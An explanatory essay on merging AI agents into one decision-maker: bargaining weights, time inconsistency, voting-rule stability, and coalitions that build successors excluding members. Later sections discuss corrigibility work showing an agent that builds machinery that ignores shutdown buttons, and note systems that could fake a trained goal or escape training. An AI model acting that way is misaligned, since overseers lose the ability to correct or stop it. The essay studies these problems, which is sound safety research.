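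Suppose the job offer doesn't come, and someone offers to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. A couple that compared only the two cities would pay. But the same person could have charged them earlier to change their fallback from Boston to Atlanta, so they would have paid twice to end up back in Boston. Garrabrant's couple refuses the second trade because it follows the plan it would have made before hearing about the job.

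*On The Independence Axiom* connects this with Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem that an agent must satisfy Independence if it carries out its plans and considers only what can still happen when making each choice. An agent that violates Independence can therefore protect itself by dropping the second condition and keeping the first. This defence is called resolute choice, and Thornley gives the same one for agents with incomplete preferences.

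One reader of Garrabrant's argument objected that Bob could insure Alice by promising to compensate her if they ended up in Boston, and that both might do better that way. Garrabrant answered that he was assuming no efficient compensation was available, which is why he chose such a large decision. He also asked why the couple could not have preferences if Bob can. The reply was that a group's decision rule lacks basic properties of preferences and should be called a procedure. Another reader suggested keeping Independence and giving the couple a utility function that treats Boston after a lost job offer as a different outcome from Boston otherwise.

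### The weighted sum inside the product

The couple's plan turns out to maximize an ordinary weighted sum as well. Suppose the plan with the highest product gives two members expected utilities *m*₁ and *m*₂, both above zero, and some other plan would give them *v*₁ and *v*₂. The group could follow the other plan with a small probability *ε* and its best plan otherwise. Since that mixture can't have a higher product,

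(*m*₁ + *ε*(*v*₁ − *m*₁)) · (*m*₂ + *ε*(*v*₂ − *m*₂)) ≤ *m*₁*m*₂.

Multiply out the left side, subtract *m*₁*m*₂ from both sides and divide by *ε*. As *ε* shrinks to zero, what remains is

*m*₂(*v*₁ − *m*₁) + *m*₁(*v*₂ − *m*₂) ≤ 0,

and dividing by *m*₁*m*₂ gives

*v*₁/*m*₁ + *v*₂/*m*₂ ≤ 2.

The best plan scores 2 on the left side, because *m*₁/*m*₁ and *m*₂/*m*₂ are both 1. No plan scores higher, so the plan that maximizes the product also maximizes a weighted sum in which each member's weight is 1 divided by its expected utility under that plan. A member with low expected utility therefore gets a large weight.

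In the couple's case, Alice's weight is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 and Bob's is 1/8.2 ≈ 0.12. If the job offer doesn't come, Atlanta scores 1.49 and Boston 1.27, so a maximizer with these weights also moves to Atlanta, without needing a separate utility for living in Boston after the job falls through. If California had never been an option, the best plan would have been Boston, which gives weights of 1 and 1/3 and scores of 2 for Boston and 1.83 for Atlanta. The couple's preference changes because the weights depend on the whole set of possible plans, including the branches that don't happen.

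Once a group has committed to a plan, it acts under that plan like a utility maximizer with fixed weights, except in how it breaks ties. The members can use the geometric objective to choose the weights fairly, but it doesn't give any of them a veto afterward. A group that recalculated its weights after every event would sometimes abandon its own plan.

### Before and after the coin

Recalculating has a downside even when nobody is trying to exploit the group. Suppose two members will divide one unit of a resource, and each gets utility equal to the square root of its share. Before they divide it, a fair coin flip determines which member's utility from any share is halved.

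If they bargain after the coin, the product is √*x* · ½√(1 − *x*), where *x* is the luckier member's share. The factor of one half doesn't affect which *x* is best, so they split equally every time. If they commit beforehand to a maximizer with equal weights, it maximizes √*x* + ½√(1 − *x*). This sum is largest when a little more of the resource would add the same amount for either member, which happens when 1 − *x* is a quarter of *x*, so *x* = 0.8.

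| | Luckier member's share | Luckier member gets | Unlucky member gets | Each expects before the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain after the coin | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.354 | 0.530 |
| Commit beforehand | 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.224 | 0.559 |

Both members expect about 5% more if they commit. Maximizing the geometric objective before the coin flip leads to the same commitment. Each member then expects 0.559, so both have the same weight, 1/0.559.

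After the coin toss, the unlucky member has 0.224 but could get 0.354 by bargaining again, so it wants to reopen the deal. If it still has a veto and the default is an equal split, it can block the agreed division. If the default is the agreed division, the luckier member can veto any renegotiation. A merger removes the problem by taking away both members' vetoes.

Repetition can sometimes give the members enough reason to keep the deal without merging. Suppose they face a new coin flip every day, and after one breach they split equally from then on. By reopening the deal, the unlucky member gains 0.130 today but loses an expected 0.029 on every later day. Keeping the deal is worthwhile only if the member values each day at least 82% as much as the day before. For a single large decision, the members need another way to bind themselves.

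### Members who discount the future differently

The argument so far does not account for time. Even members with the same beliefs may care about the future to different degrees, in which case a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can rank the same options differently on different days.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, use an example with two people, Constantine and Patience. Constantine values each day half as much as the day before, and Patience values it 80% as much. They share everything and maximize the sum of their utilities. Ten units today are worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the pair, and fifteen tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the ten today. If both dates are one day later, the ten units are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the fifteen are worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the fifteen. When the day comes, they face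 the first choice again and take the ten.

Each of them is consistent alone, since Constantine would always take the ten and Patience would always wait. Jackson and Yariv prove that when members share a common stream of benefits and discount it at different rates, a group utility function that respects unanimous preferences must be inconsistent over time in this way, unless it is simply one member's utility function. In the journal version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), they also show that voting doesn't help, because voting methods without a dictator produce intransitive choices.

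Jackson and Yariv intend the result to cover conflicting motives inside one person too. In *Collective Time Preferences*, an early version of this work, they conclude that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be inconsistent over time. They also ran laboratory experiments in which one participant chose payment streams for others who discounted at different rates. Three quarters of these planners favoured the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Because the planners were deciding for others, the experiments show how people combine conflicting interests, not how a committee would bargain over them.

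In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal object that Jackson and Yariv's condition combines two separate requirements, time consistency and time invariance. An agent is time consistent if it still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes. It is time invariant if it applies the same preferences on every date, with delays measured from the present. A group can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance.

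Constantine and Patience can do this by continuing to discount from the day they merged. On the second day, the merged agent gives Constantine a weight of 0.5 and Patience 0.8, and it waits for the fifteen units as planned. But the ratio of Patience's weight to Constantine's grows by a factor of 1.6 every day, reaching 110 to 1 after ten days. This resembles the market in which patient traders outlast impatient ones, although here nobody bets or learns.

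Members with different discount rates can therefore either reset the weights every day and keep reversing their plans, or keep their plans and let the most patient member take over. A veto would help somewhat, because if the committee needs unanimous consent to depart from an adopted plan, Patience can block the switch to ten units. But if this rule covers every adopted plan, the committee also keeps the plans that turn out badly for one member.

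### Ngo's objections and the replies

In 2025 Richard Ngo argued that merging into an expected utility maximizer is a poor choice for members that don't fully trust each other. His first example is Alice and Bob dividing cakes, each with utility proportional to the number of cakes they receive. The frontier is again flat, and Ngo adds that when the merged agent is indifferent, a tiny incentive can decide who gets all the cakes. A coin flip treats Alice and Bob equally, but the loser then has good reason to back out.

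One commenter answered that Ngo hadn't taken the members' utility functions seriously. If Alice values the twentieth cake as much as the first, she should be happy to get nothing half the time in exchange for slightly more than twice as many cakes the other half. Such deals exist whenever cake may turn out to be cheaper for one member than for the other. Suppose they have 12 dollars, and a cake will cost one of them 1 dollar and the other 2 dollars, with each equally likely to get the lower price. If each spends 6 dollars, each expects 4.5 cakes. If all the money goes to whoever has the lower price, each expects 6. Members whose utility grows more slowly than their share can add their utilities, using weights they have bargained over, and the resulting division will give something to both.

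Ngo agreed with all this but thought the scheme would fail if the bargaining was less than ideal, for three reasons. Members have an incentive to lie about how hard it is to provide cake for them, a member that learns it will get no more cake has an incentive to defect, and outsiders can manipulate the result. For example, an ally of Alice might offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and the merged agent would then spend Bob's money on pies for Alice.

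A member can gain a lot by lying. In the square-root example without the coin, an agent with equal weights gives each member half. If one member convinces the designers of the merged agent that its utility from every share is twice its true utility, it gets 0.8. This lie doesn't change the division under the geometric objective, because doubling one member's utility only doubles the product, but a different lie does. Suppose two members with utility proportional to money divide 100 dollars, and neither would get anything without an agreement. If one of them falsely claims that it could get 40 on its own, the product becomes (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), and its share rises from 50 to 70.

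Members of one AI system might be able to inspect each other's utility functions, which would make lying harder, and a change to their shared code might prevent defection. These measures do less to address Ngo's worry about unforeseen choices, because the members have to agree on weights before they know what decisions the merged agent will face. Different sets of weights can lead to the same decision in every familiar case but to different decisions in a new one.

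David and John would have accepted both swaps under any ratio of their weights between 1:2 and 2:1, so they might not have cared which ratio they signed. Then someone offers to swap their pepperoni pizza for a new one that is worth 5 to David and nothing to John. If David's weight is twice John's, the new pizza wins by 10 to 7. If John's is twice David's, the pepperoni wins by 8 to 5. John would have vetoed this swap when they were a committee, but the merged agent may accept it, depending on which ratio they signed.

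A policy that specified the choice in every possible situation would avoid this surprise, but Ngo points out that no realistic bargainer could write one. He proposes that members instead agree on a procedure that each does best by following, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece.

Another commenter defended the merger with the frontier argument. Any procedure that leaves the members below the frontier wastes gains they could all have had, and realistic frontiers are usually curved, so the members won't even need to flip a coin. This is right if the members know where the frontier is. If they don't, a procedure that wastes a little on every decision may be better for a cautious member than a weighted sum that is optimal by the estimates available when it agrees to the merger. The commenter who had defended the deal over cake prices also thought that imperfect information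 and changes in the concepts members use to describe the world were more serious obstacles than the cake example.

### Do many learned goals become one?

The members in these arguments know their goals and bargain over them. A system that acquires many goals through training may never get to that point. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked why people expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have one final goal that nothing inside the system can change. He described such a goal as a wrapper around the system's abilities, which all serve the goal and never alter it. A follow-up, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), treats this structure as the source of much of the difficulty of alignment. An AGI more like a person might be uncertain about its values and open to persuasion.

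*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (Ruthenis, 2022) argues that training pushes toward the wrapper. Suppose training rewards success at one goal in a wide variety of situations. Any other goal will sometimes distract the system and lower its score, and training will then weaken that goal in proportion to the distraction. In the long run only the rewarded goal should remain. The committee's members don't bargain in this account, and goals that lose out get no weight in the result.

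Commenters on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* found several gaps in its argument. A system could learn what training rewards and act accordingly while wanting something else, and it would be indistinguishable in training from a system with the rewarded goal. A system could also avoid further changes by ceasing to explore or by escaping training. And the claim that enough training produces the rewarded goal is true by definition if "enough" means as much as it takes to produce that goal.

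Ruthenis then argued more narrowly that a system in a complex environment can't store a habit for every situation, so it needs machinery that makes new ones. He expected training to point this machinery at the rewarded goal and give it power over the older habits. His main critic accepted that the system would have such machinery, but not that the machinery would control the rest of the system. In the critic's view, a system with many learned goals could use it in unfamiliar situations, store the new habit and otherwise work as before. Both agreed that training might fail to instil the intended goal. They argued from general features of training and from analogies with human evolution, and neither had an experiment that could distinguish a system with one goal from a system with many.

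Reflection is another route to a single goal, and the merger argument applies here too. One reply to nostalgebraist's *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* compares a mind with changing goals to Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice would like to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. If neither version can defeat the other, both may prefer to merge into one agent with a compromise between their goals, because otherwise they waste effort undoing each other's work. Another respondent expects intelligent parts of one mind to agree on a Pareto optimal policy, so that the mind acts as if it had a utility function. This respondent thinks the process would look like a person reflecting on their values.

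The same respondent, however, thinks a mind's values depend on the situation and change as it meets new situations, rather than beginning as a fixed list of members. Someone with everyday values such as "don't steal" and "be nice" may find that they give little guidance on which charity to support, and may turn to utilitarianism. But utilitarianism also applies to stealing, so it could override the older values. Those values might lead the person to limit utilitarianism to certain questions, modify it until it agrees with them on familiar cases, or reject it.

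That negotiation is possible only if the older values can still block changes. If they had already merged into a fixed sum, the mind could use utilitarianism as a tool for choosing charities, but it would have no reason to give utilitarianism any weight of its own, because spending resources on it for its own sake would lower the existing sum.

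## How a coalition can build a successor that excludes other members

Every member agrees to a merger, and each gets some weight in the resulting agent. But if a committee decides by vote, members with enough votes may not need the others' agreement. They can build a successor that pursues only their own goals, leaving the rest with no say in what it does. A voting-based agent has ensemble stability if the successors it builds still represent all its members.

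The term comes from *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong. The thread is about a proposal that Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord made in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Delegates for a theory with 10% of the seats can still win on the issues that matter most to them by supporting other delegates on other issues.

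One commenter reported a problem that two MIRIx Boston workshops, linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had failed to solve. Suppose an AI gets its values from a parliament of value systems and is designing a more powerful successor, and someone proposes that the successor represent only some of those systems. The systems that would be included will vote for the proposal and the others against it, so it passes if the included systems hold a majority. The commenter saw two possible remedies. One was a voting system that reliably prevents this, but nothing the workshops tried worked. The other was a special rule for building successors, which would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes, and the commenter expected that to be hard to write.

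### Three members and one vote

Suppose a committee of three members, Ada, Ben and Cleo, chooses its successor by majority vote. Each member scores outcomes from 0 (it gets nothing it wants) to 1 (it gets everything it wants). A successor that represents all three would give each of them 0.6. One that represents only Ada and Ben would give them 0.7 each and Cleo 0. Ada and Ben vote for the second design and win, although its total score is 1.4 and the first design's is 1.8.

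In Bostrom and Ord's parliament, a minority protects itself by trading votes. But if the successor will make all later decisions, Cleo has no later votes to trade. Another commenter in the thread had already raised this problem for any parliament with only one decision to make, such as a choice on one's deathbed. If one theory slightly prefers an option and a slightly less probable theory considers that option vastly worse than the alternative, the first theory wins the vote.

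Cleo could still offer Ada and Ben better terms for a successor that includes all three. If the members can transfer utility one for one, Cleo might propose a design that gives Ada and Ben 0.75 each and Cleo 0.3. Ada and Ben would both prefer this to 0.7, so the threat of exclusion can halve Cleo's share even if nobody carries it out.

That deal isn't safe either, because Ada and Cleo have 1.05 between them and could have 1.4 if they excluded Ben. No division is safe, since every pair would need at least 1.4. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least 4.2. That sum counts each member twice, so the committee would need at least 2.1 altogether, and it has only 1.8. Which pair ends up in control depends on who makes proposals and when the voting stops.

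Members may decline to exclude others if they expect the exclusions to continue. Suppose a strict majority decides, the remaining members gain each time the group shrinks, and everyone can foresee who would go next. A group of two is safe from further exclusions because neither member has a majority alone. A group of three is unsafe because two members can drop the third. In a group of four, dropping one member takes three votes and leaves an unsafe group of three. The member who would go next therefore votes no, and the four stay together. Groups of five, six or seven can shrink to a safe group of four, but a group of eight can't, because four votes are not a majority of eight. The safe sizes are the powers of two. A designer could hardly rely on this pattern, since one short-sighted member or a slight difference in voting power would break it.

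### A bloc that never dissolves

Building such a successor is almost the same as forming a permanent majority bloc, as noted in a reply to the comment on ensemble stability. If Ada and Ben can bind themselves to settle every question privately and then vote together, they don't have to build anything to ensure that Cleo, which keeps its vote, can never win against them.

The one difference identified in the reply is in how Bostrom and Ord's delegates think about voting. The delegates believe the parliament chooses by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes always wins. The belief is meant to stop a bloc with 51% of the votes from behaving as if it had absolute power. Delegates therefore expect a separate draw for every future issue. A vote on a successor replaces all those draws with one, because whoever wins it also wins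 every later issue.

Consider a delegation with 40% of the votes and ten issues to come.

| What the delegation wants | Ten separate lotteries | One lottery over successors |
|---|---|---|
| To win as many issues as possible | 4 issues on average | 4 issues on average |
| To win at least one issue | 99.4% chance | 40% chance |
| To win all ten issues | 0.01% chance | 40% chance |

If the value of winning each issue doesn't depend on the others, the delegation has no reason to prefer either arrangement. It should oppose a vote on successors if it needs to win only one issue, and welcome the vote if it needs to win every issue.

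The imaginary lottery can even let a minority exclude a majority. Another commenter in the thread observed that delegates who don't know that the option with the most votes wins have no reason to combine behind a single option. Suppose 70% of the delegates want a successor that represents everyone but are evenly split over four designs, while the other 30% vote for a design that represents only themselves. Each inclusive design gets 17.5%, so the exclusive one wins. The majority sees no danger in splitting its votes because it believes it has a 70% chance of an inclusive successor either way.

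### Agreeing in advance not to exclude anyone

The reply also suggested a remedy. Before the members know which proposals will come up, and in what order, it would be in each one's interest to agree not to vote for successors that leave someone out. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo know that some pair will exclude the third member but think every pair equally likely. Each has a two-thirds chance of being an insider and expects

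2/3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.467,

which is less than the 0.6 that the compromise offers. All three would sign a ban. They would refuse only if insiders got more than 0.9.

However, a member who expects to make the first proposal may refuse to sign the ban. If Ada knows that it will propose first, it can choose either of the others as its partner and be sure of 0.7, rather than the 0.6 it would get from the compromise. More generally, a member gains from refusing the ban if its chance of being an insider is above 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. According to the reply, this decision depends on how much of its potential value a member expects to get through negotiation. Members who expect less have less reason to support a ban. If the compromise gave each member only 0.3, a 43% chance of being an insider would be enough to make refusal worthwhile, and all three members would already have that.

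Ben and Cleo could pass the ban by majority over Ada's objection. If Ada is equally likely to pick either of them, each expects only 0.35 without a ban. But any two members could also repeal the ban, and Ada can offer Ben 0.7 to help her do so. The ban lasts only if repealing it takes more votes than an ordinary decision.

### Voting rules that survive their own vote

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting rules a group would keep if it could use its current rule to vote on replacing that rule. In their model, *n* voters decide whether to make a change or keep the status quo, and the change passes if at least *s* of them support it. A rule *s* is self-stable if, for every other rule, fewer than *s* voters prefer it to *s*.

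The voters compare rules before they know which changes will come up. Each voter *i* knows only the probability *p*ᵢ that it will favour a change, and it gets 1 if the decision goes its way and 0 otherwise. Once the voters know which side they are on, being able to alter the rule doesn't affect the outcome. Supporters who lack the votes to pass a change also lack the votes to lower the threshold, because everyone who opposes the change will vote against both.

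To choose a rule, a voter considers each possible number of supporters and asks whether it would more likely be among the supporters or the opponents. If all voters have the same *p*, each is more likely to be on the larger side, so they all want simple majority rule, even if every voter expects to oppose 99% of changes.

Simple majority rule can be unstable when some voters are more likely than others to favour change. Barbera and Jackson describe ten voters, four of whom favour a change with probability 0.01 and six with probability 0.99. The cautious four prefer a threshold of eight votes, and the eager six prefer four. Under simple majority, which takes six votes, the eager voters can lower the threshold to four. The cautious voters then have enough votes to raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable, meaning that the voters would not use them to adopt a different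 threshold.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. In another of their examples, voters 1, 2 and 3 each favour a change with probability 1/2, voter 4 with probability 3/8 and voter 5 with probability 3/16.

| Votes needed | Who would vote to change the rule | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | Higher |
| 2 | Voters 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
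| 5 | All five | Lower |

This group could alternate forever between requiring two votes and requiring three. Barbera and Jackson prove that this can't happen if there are only two types of voter, as in the group of ten.

### When members would give up the veto

If every member has a veto, the threshold is *n*. In both examples, all the voters want to lower this threshold, so they would unanimously give up their vetoes. The same reasoning gives a general test for when voters would do this.

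Lowering the threshold from *n* to *n* − 1 matters only when exactly one voter objects. A voter wants to keep the veto if it is at least as likely to be that lone objector as the other voters are combined. Its chance of being the lone objector is proportional to its odds of opposing a change, (1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ. Unanimity is therefore self-stable exactly when some voter's odds of opposing a change are at least the sum of the other voters' odds.

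In the group of five, the odds are 1, 1, 1, 1.67 and 4.33. Even the last voter would rather lower the threshold, because 4.33 is just below the others' total of 4.67. If three members instead oppose changes with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 10%, their odds are 1, 0.11 and 0.11. The veto then remains in place because the first member's odds exceed the others' total of 0.22, so this member won't agree to give it up.

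The test assumes that getting a wanted change is worth as much as blocking an unwanted one. A designer usually gives members vetoes because some unwanted changes would do great harm. Suppose an unwanted change costs a member *L* times what a wanted change brings, and that all members are equally likely to object. When one member out of *n* objects, each has a 1/*n* chance of being the objector, so they all keep the veto if

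*L*/*n* ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n*, or *L* ≥ *n* − 1.

In a committee of three, members will keep their vetoes if an unwanted change hurts at least twice as much as a wanted one helps. In a committee of ten, it has to hurt at least nine times as much.

### A stricter rule for amendments

Many institutions use one voting threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. The US Senate, for example, passes laws by majority but needs 67 votes out of 100 to change its rules. Barbera and Jackson call such a pair a constitution and write it (*s*, *S*), where *s* is the number of votes needed for ordinary decisions and *S* is the number needed to replace *s*. A constitution is self-stable if, for every alternative to *s*, fewer than *S* voters prefer that alternative.

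They prove that every group has at least one self-stable constitution. Majority rule for ordinary business with unanimity for amendments is always self-stable, because some voter wants a threshold at least as high as a majority and would object to lowering it, and another wants one no higher and would object to raising it. A two-thirds requirement for amendments may not be enough. If seven of the ten voters in the earlier example were eager and three cautious, the seven could lower the ordinary threshold from six votes to four.

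The reverse arrangement, in which changing a rule takes fewer votes than the rule itself requires, tends not to last. Until 2000, California required two thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 reduced it to 55% that year and passed with 53.4% of the vote, less than even the new threshold.

A strict amendment rule also can't preserve a veto that every member wants to give up. The draft constitution for the European Union, which Barbera and Jackson quote, would have let the European Council decide unanimously to stop requiring unanimity among ministers in a given area.

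The model also leaves out the kind of change Ada and Ben want. Its rules count votes regardless of who casts them, while a successor that excludes Cleo gives power to two particular members. If all three are equally likely to favour changes, majority rule is self-stable against every other threshold, but Ada and Ben still prefer a successor of their own. Cleo can stop them only if amendments require unanimity, because under any lower requirement a group just large enough to meet it can agree to exclude the rest.

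### Rules that choose themselves

A self-stable rule only has to avoid losing to a challenger. *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) sets a harder test, in which a rule must select itself when the group uses it to choose among several rules that include it. The members rank the rules by the outcomes they would produce. This setting assumes complete information about the members' preferences, as the later paper *Self-selective social choice functions* explains.

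Plurality rule, under which the option with the most first places wins, fails the test in a group of seven with these rankings.

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | b | a |

Plurality selects a. A rival rule selects the option that beats each of the others in a two-way vote. That option is b, which beats a by four votes to three and c by five to two. If the group uses plurality to choose between the two rules, the four members who prefer b to a vote for the rival rule, and plurality loses.

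The rival has the same trouble when majority preferences run in a circle. Suppose three members rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. No option beats both of the others, so the rule needs some way to break the deadlock, and say it picks a. Two of the three members prefer c to a. In a two-way vote, they will therefore replace the rule with one that picks c. Picking b or c instead only changes which two members object. (A commenter in the parliament thread used the same three rankings to argue that a parliament that decides each question as it arises can have cyclical preferences.)

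A dictatorship always selects itself, because the dictator chooses whichever rule delivers its favourite option, and its own dictatorship does. Koray proves that, among unanimous and neutral rules, only dictatorships always select themselves. A unanimous rule selects any option that every member ranks first, and a neutral rule treats all options alike. The theorem also requires the rule to work for any finite number of options and any strict rankings of them. Koray shows that a unanimous and neutral rule always selects itself if and only if it meets two other standard requirements. No member can gain by misstating its preferences, and options the group doesn't choose can't affect its choice, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

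The theorem doesn't imply that a committee with vetoes must become a dictatorship, because a veto rule isn't neutral. It keeps the present state unless everyone agrees to leave it. Barbera and Jackson give this protection of the status quo as one reason they get stable rules where Koray gets only dictators. But building a successor can remove that protection. If the old system has to be replaced and the members are choosing among new designs, none of the designs is the status quo, and the old voting rule may be just one more candidate.

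### What counts as a successor

Requiring unanimity for amendments lets Cleo veto any successor that leaves it out, but only if the committee recognizes that it is building a successor. An AI system might routinely write scripts, train small models and hand tasks to other programs, and most of this is ordinary business that a majority can approve.

One possible definition covers any new system that will control more than 10% of the committee's resources. Ada and Ben could then build eleven systems that control 9% each, for a total of 99%, without triggering Cleo's veto. Counting these systems together would require a rule for which programs belong together, and Ada and Ben would have a reason to make theirs look unrelated. If the definition instead covered every program, even routine tasks would need unanimity, and the separate rule for ordinary decisions would have no use.

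Instead of building anything, Ada and Ben could also vote as a permanent bloc or give resources to an outside system that already shares their goals. A definition broad enough to cover both would have to include promises and payments as well as software.

Even when everyone agrees that a design is a successor, they may disagree about whether it represents Cleo. Ada and Ben could give Cleo a seat with 1% of the influence weight. If each decision goes entirely to the side with the larger weighted gain, that seat may be worth almost nothing. Counting the successor's members would not reveal this, so the rule would have to specify how much influence or expected utility each member must keep. The members may disagree about how to estimate either.

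Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give a general reason to expect trouble from such definitions. In studying agents that accept correction from their programmers, they consider penalizing an agent for building new agents without shutdown buttons. They object that the penalty leaves the agent's original incentive in place, so the agent has a reason to search for actions that have the forbidden effect but don't match the forbidden description. They consider any code that runs such a search dangerous, even if the search is likely to fail. Ada and Ben have the same kind of reason to search as long as each can gain 0.1 by leaving Cleo out. The definition therefore has to withstand two members who are looking for loopholes and may be as capable as whoever wrote it.

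### Safeguards that an agent has no reason to copy

A successor can also lose a safeguard without anyone wanting to get rid of it. Soares and colleagues show how this happens with a shutdown button. Their agent takes an action, sees whether its programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function U_N for when nobody presses the button and a shutdown function U_S, which rewards stopping safely, for when somebody does. To keep the agent from trying to influence the programmers, they add a correction to U_S that makes both cases equally valuable to it. For a first action *a*, the correction is

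f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, *a*] − E[U_S | button pressed, *a*].

The agent's expected utility is then E[U_N | button not pressed, *a*] whether or not anyone presses the button. It has no incentive to change the chance of a press, and it shuts down when somebody presses. But it also has no incentive to ensure that the machines it builds shut down.

Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose that it takes slightly longer to write software that makes the machines stop on command, which lowers the project's normal value from 100 to 99. Suppose also that a shutdown in which the machines keep running scores −1,000.

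| Software | Normal value | Shutdown value | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses the machines that ignore the button because they bring one extra unit of normal value, and the correction fully compensates it for the bad shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the harm. They note that Stuart Armstrong's version of the method avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, which leads it to take bad gambles.

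Nothing in the construction agent values a working button on the machines, but on a committee, Cleo values a veto in whatever the committee builds and will spend effort to get one. That helps only if Cleo takes part in the design. If the committee leaves construction software to Ada because the task looks routine, Ada has no more reason to include Cleo's veto than the agent had to include the button. Ada can leave it out without plotting against Cleo, because the veto takes time to implement and Ada's utility function gives it no value. Each such program is small, but if the committee comes to act mainly through such programs, Cleo's veto over the committee will stop less and less of what happens.

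If every program must carry the veto, the committee has to decide how much of its resources to use on ensuring that. Soares and colleagues found the same tension between requiring an agent to pass its shutdown behaviour on to what it builds and requiring it to otherwise pursue its normal goals. They reject preserving the behaviour "at all costs", because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Cleo would set a higher limit on the resources used to preserve the veto than Ada and Ben would, but they can outvote Cleo if setting the limit counts as ordinary business.

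## What has been observed in trained systems

The arguments so far assume members with known goals and vetoes. No published experiment seems to have given AI members conflicting goals, vetoes and the freedom to abolish those vetoes, so the evidence has to come from trained systems that resemble such a committee in some respects. In a neural network, it isn't clear what would count as a member. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) proposes an answer for systems such as language models, which predict the next word of a text. In its theory, each part of the network is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the part prefers outcomes to which it gives higher probability. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability, because training pushes a language model to raise the logarithm of the probability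 it gives the right word.

### Pooling the parts of a network

Parts that form one agent need a way to combine their distributions. Linear pooling takes a weighted average,

P(*o*) = β₁P₁(*o*) + β₂P₂(*o*),

where P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are the probabilities that two parts give to outcome *o*, and the weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms instead,

log P(*o*) = β₁ log P₁(*o*) + β₂ log P₂(*o*) − log Z,

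where Z makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. This is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, turned back into probabilities. Because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, one part can almost block an outcome, as a member can under the geometric objective. If one of two equally weighted parts gives a word a probability of one in a million, it multiplies that word's score by 0.001, however likely the other part finds the word.

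A part benefits from pooling if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Suppose two equally weighted parts predict the last word of a weather forecast.

| | Part 1 alone | Part 2 alone | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.938 |
| Snow | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Hail | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Expected utility for part 1 | −0.358 | | −0.445 | −0.318 |
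| Expected utility for part 2 | | −0.358 | −0.445 | −0.318 |

Both parts gain from the logarithmic pool. The pool lowers the probability of the two words they disagree about and moves most of that probability to "rain", their shared favourite. Lee and colleagues prove that groups in which every part gains exist for any number of parts, as long as there are at least three outcomes.

When rain and snow are the only outcomes, pooling cannot benefit both parts, because there is no third outcome to move probability to. The pooled probability of rain lies between the two parts' own probabilities, so it is higher than one and lower than the other. Both parts would gain only if the one with the lower probability of rain preferred rain and the other preferred snow. But each part prefers the word it finds more likely, so the lower probability would have to be above 1/2 and the higher one below 1/2,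 which is impossible.

Linear pooling fails with any number of outcomes. It works like a lottery over which part picks the word, so part 1 gains only if it likes part 2's picks better, on average, than its own. If both parts gained, then

E₂[log P₁] + E₁[log P₂] > E₁[log P₁] + E₂[log P₂],

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over words drawn from P₁ and P₂. The opposite is always true of two different distributions, because words drawn from a distribution get a higher average log probability from it than from any other.

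Logarithmic pooling doesn't always help either. Lee and colleagues construct sets of parts for which no choice of weights leaves every part better off. They also show that a part can gain while one of its own subparts loses, so a part's consent is weak evidence that its subparts benefit.

The parts in the model can't refuse to join or choose their weights, so the requirement that every part benefit only resembles unanimous consent. What counts as a part also depends partly on how one describes the system. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different parts, so finding a mathematical decomposition doesn't show that the network contains those parts.

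### Suppressing an unwanted persona

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful makes it easier to draw out a hostile character. In their analysis, if the helpful part ("Luigi") gains weight but the model's overall behaviour has to stay close to what it was, something has to cancel most of the extra push toward helpfulness. Trainers often limit changes in behaviour this way to preserve a model's other abilities.

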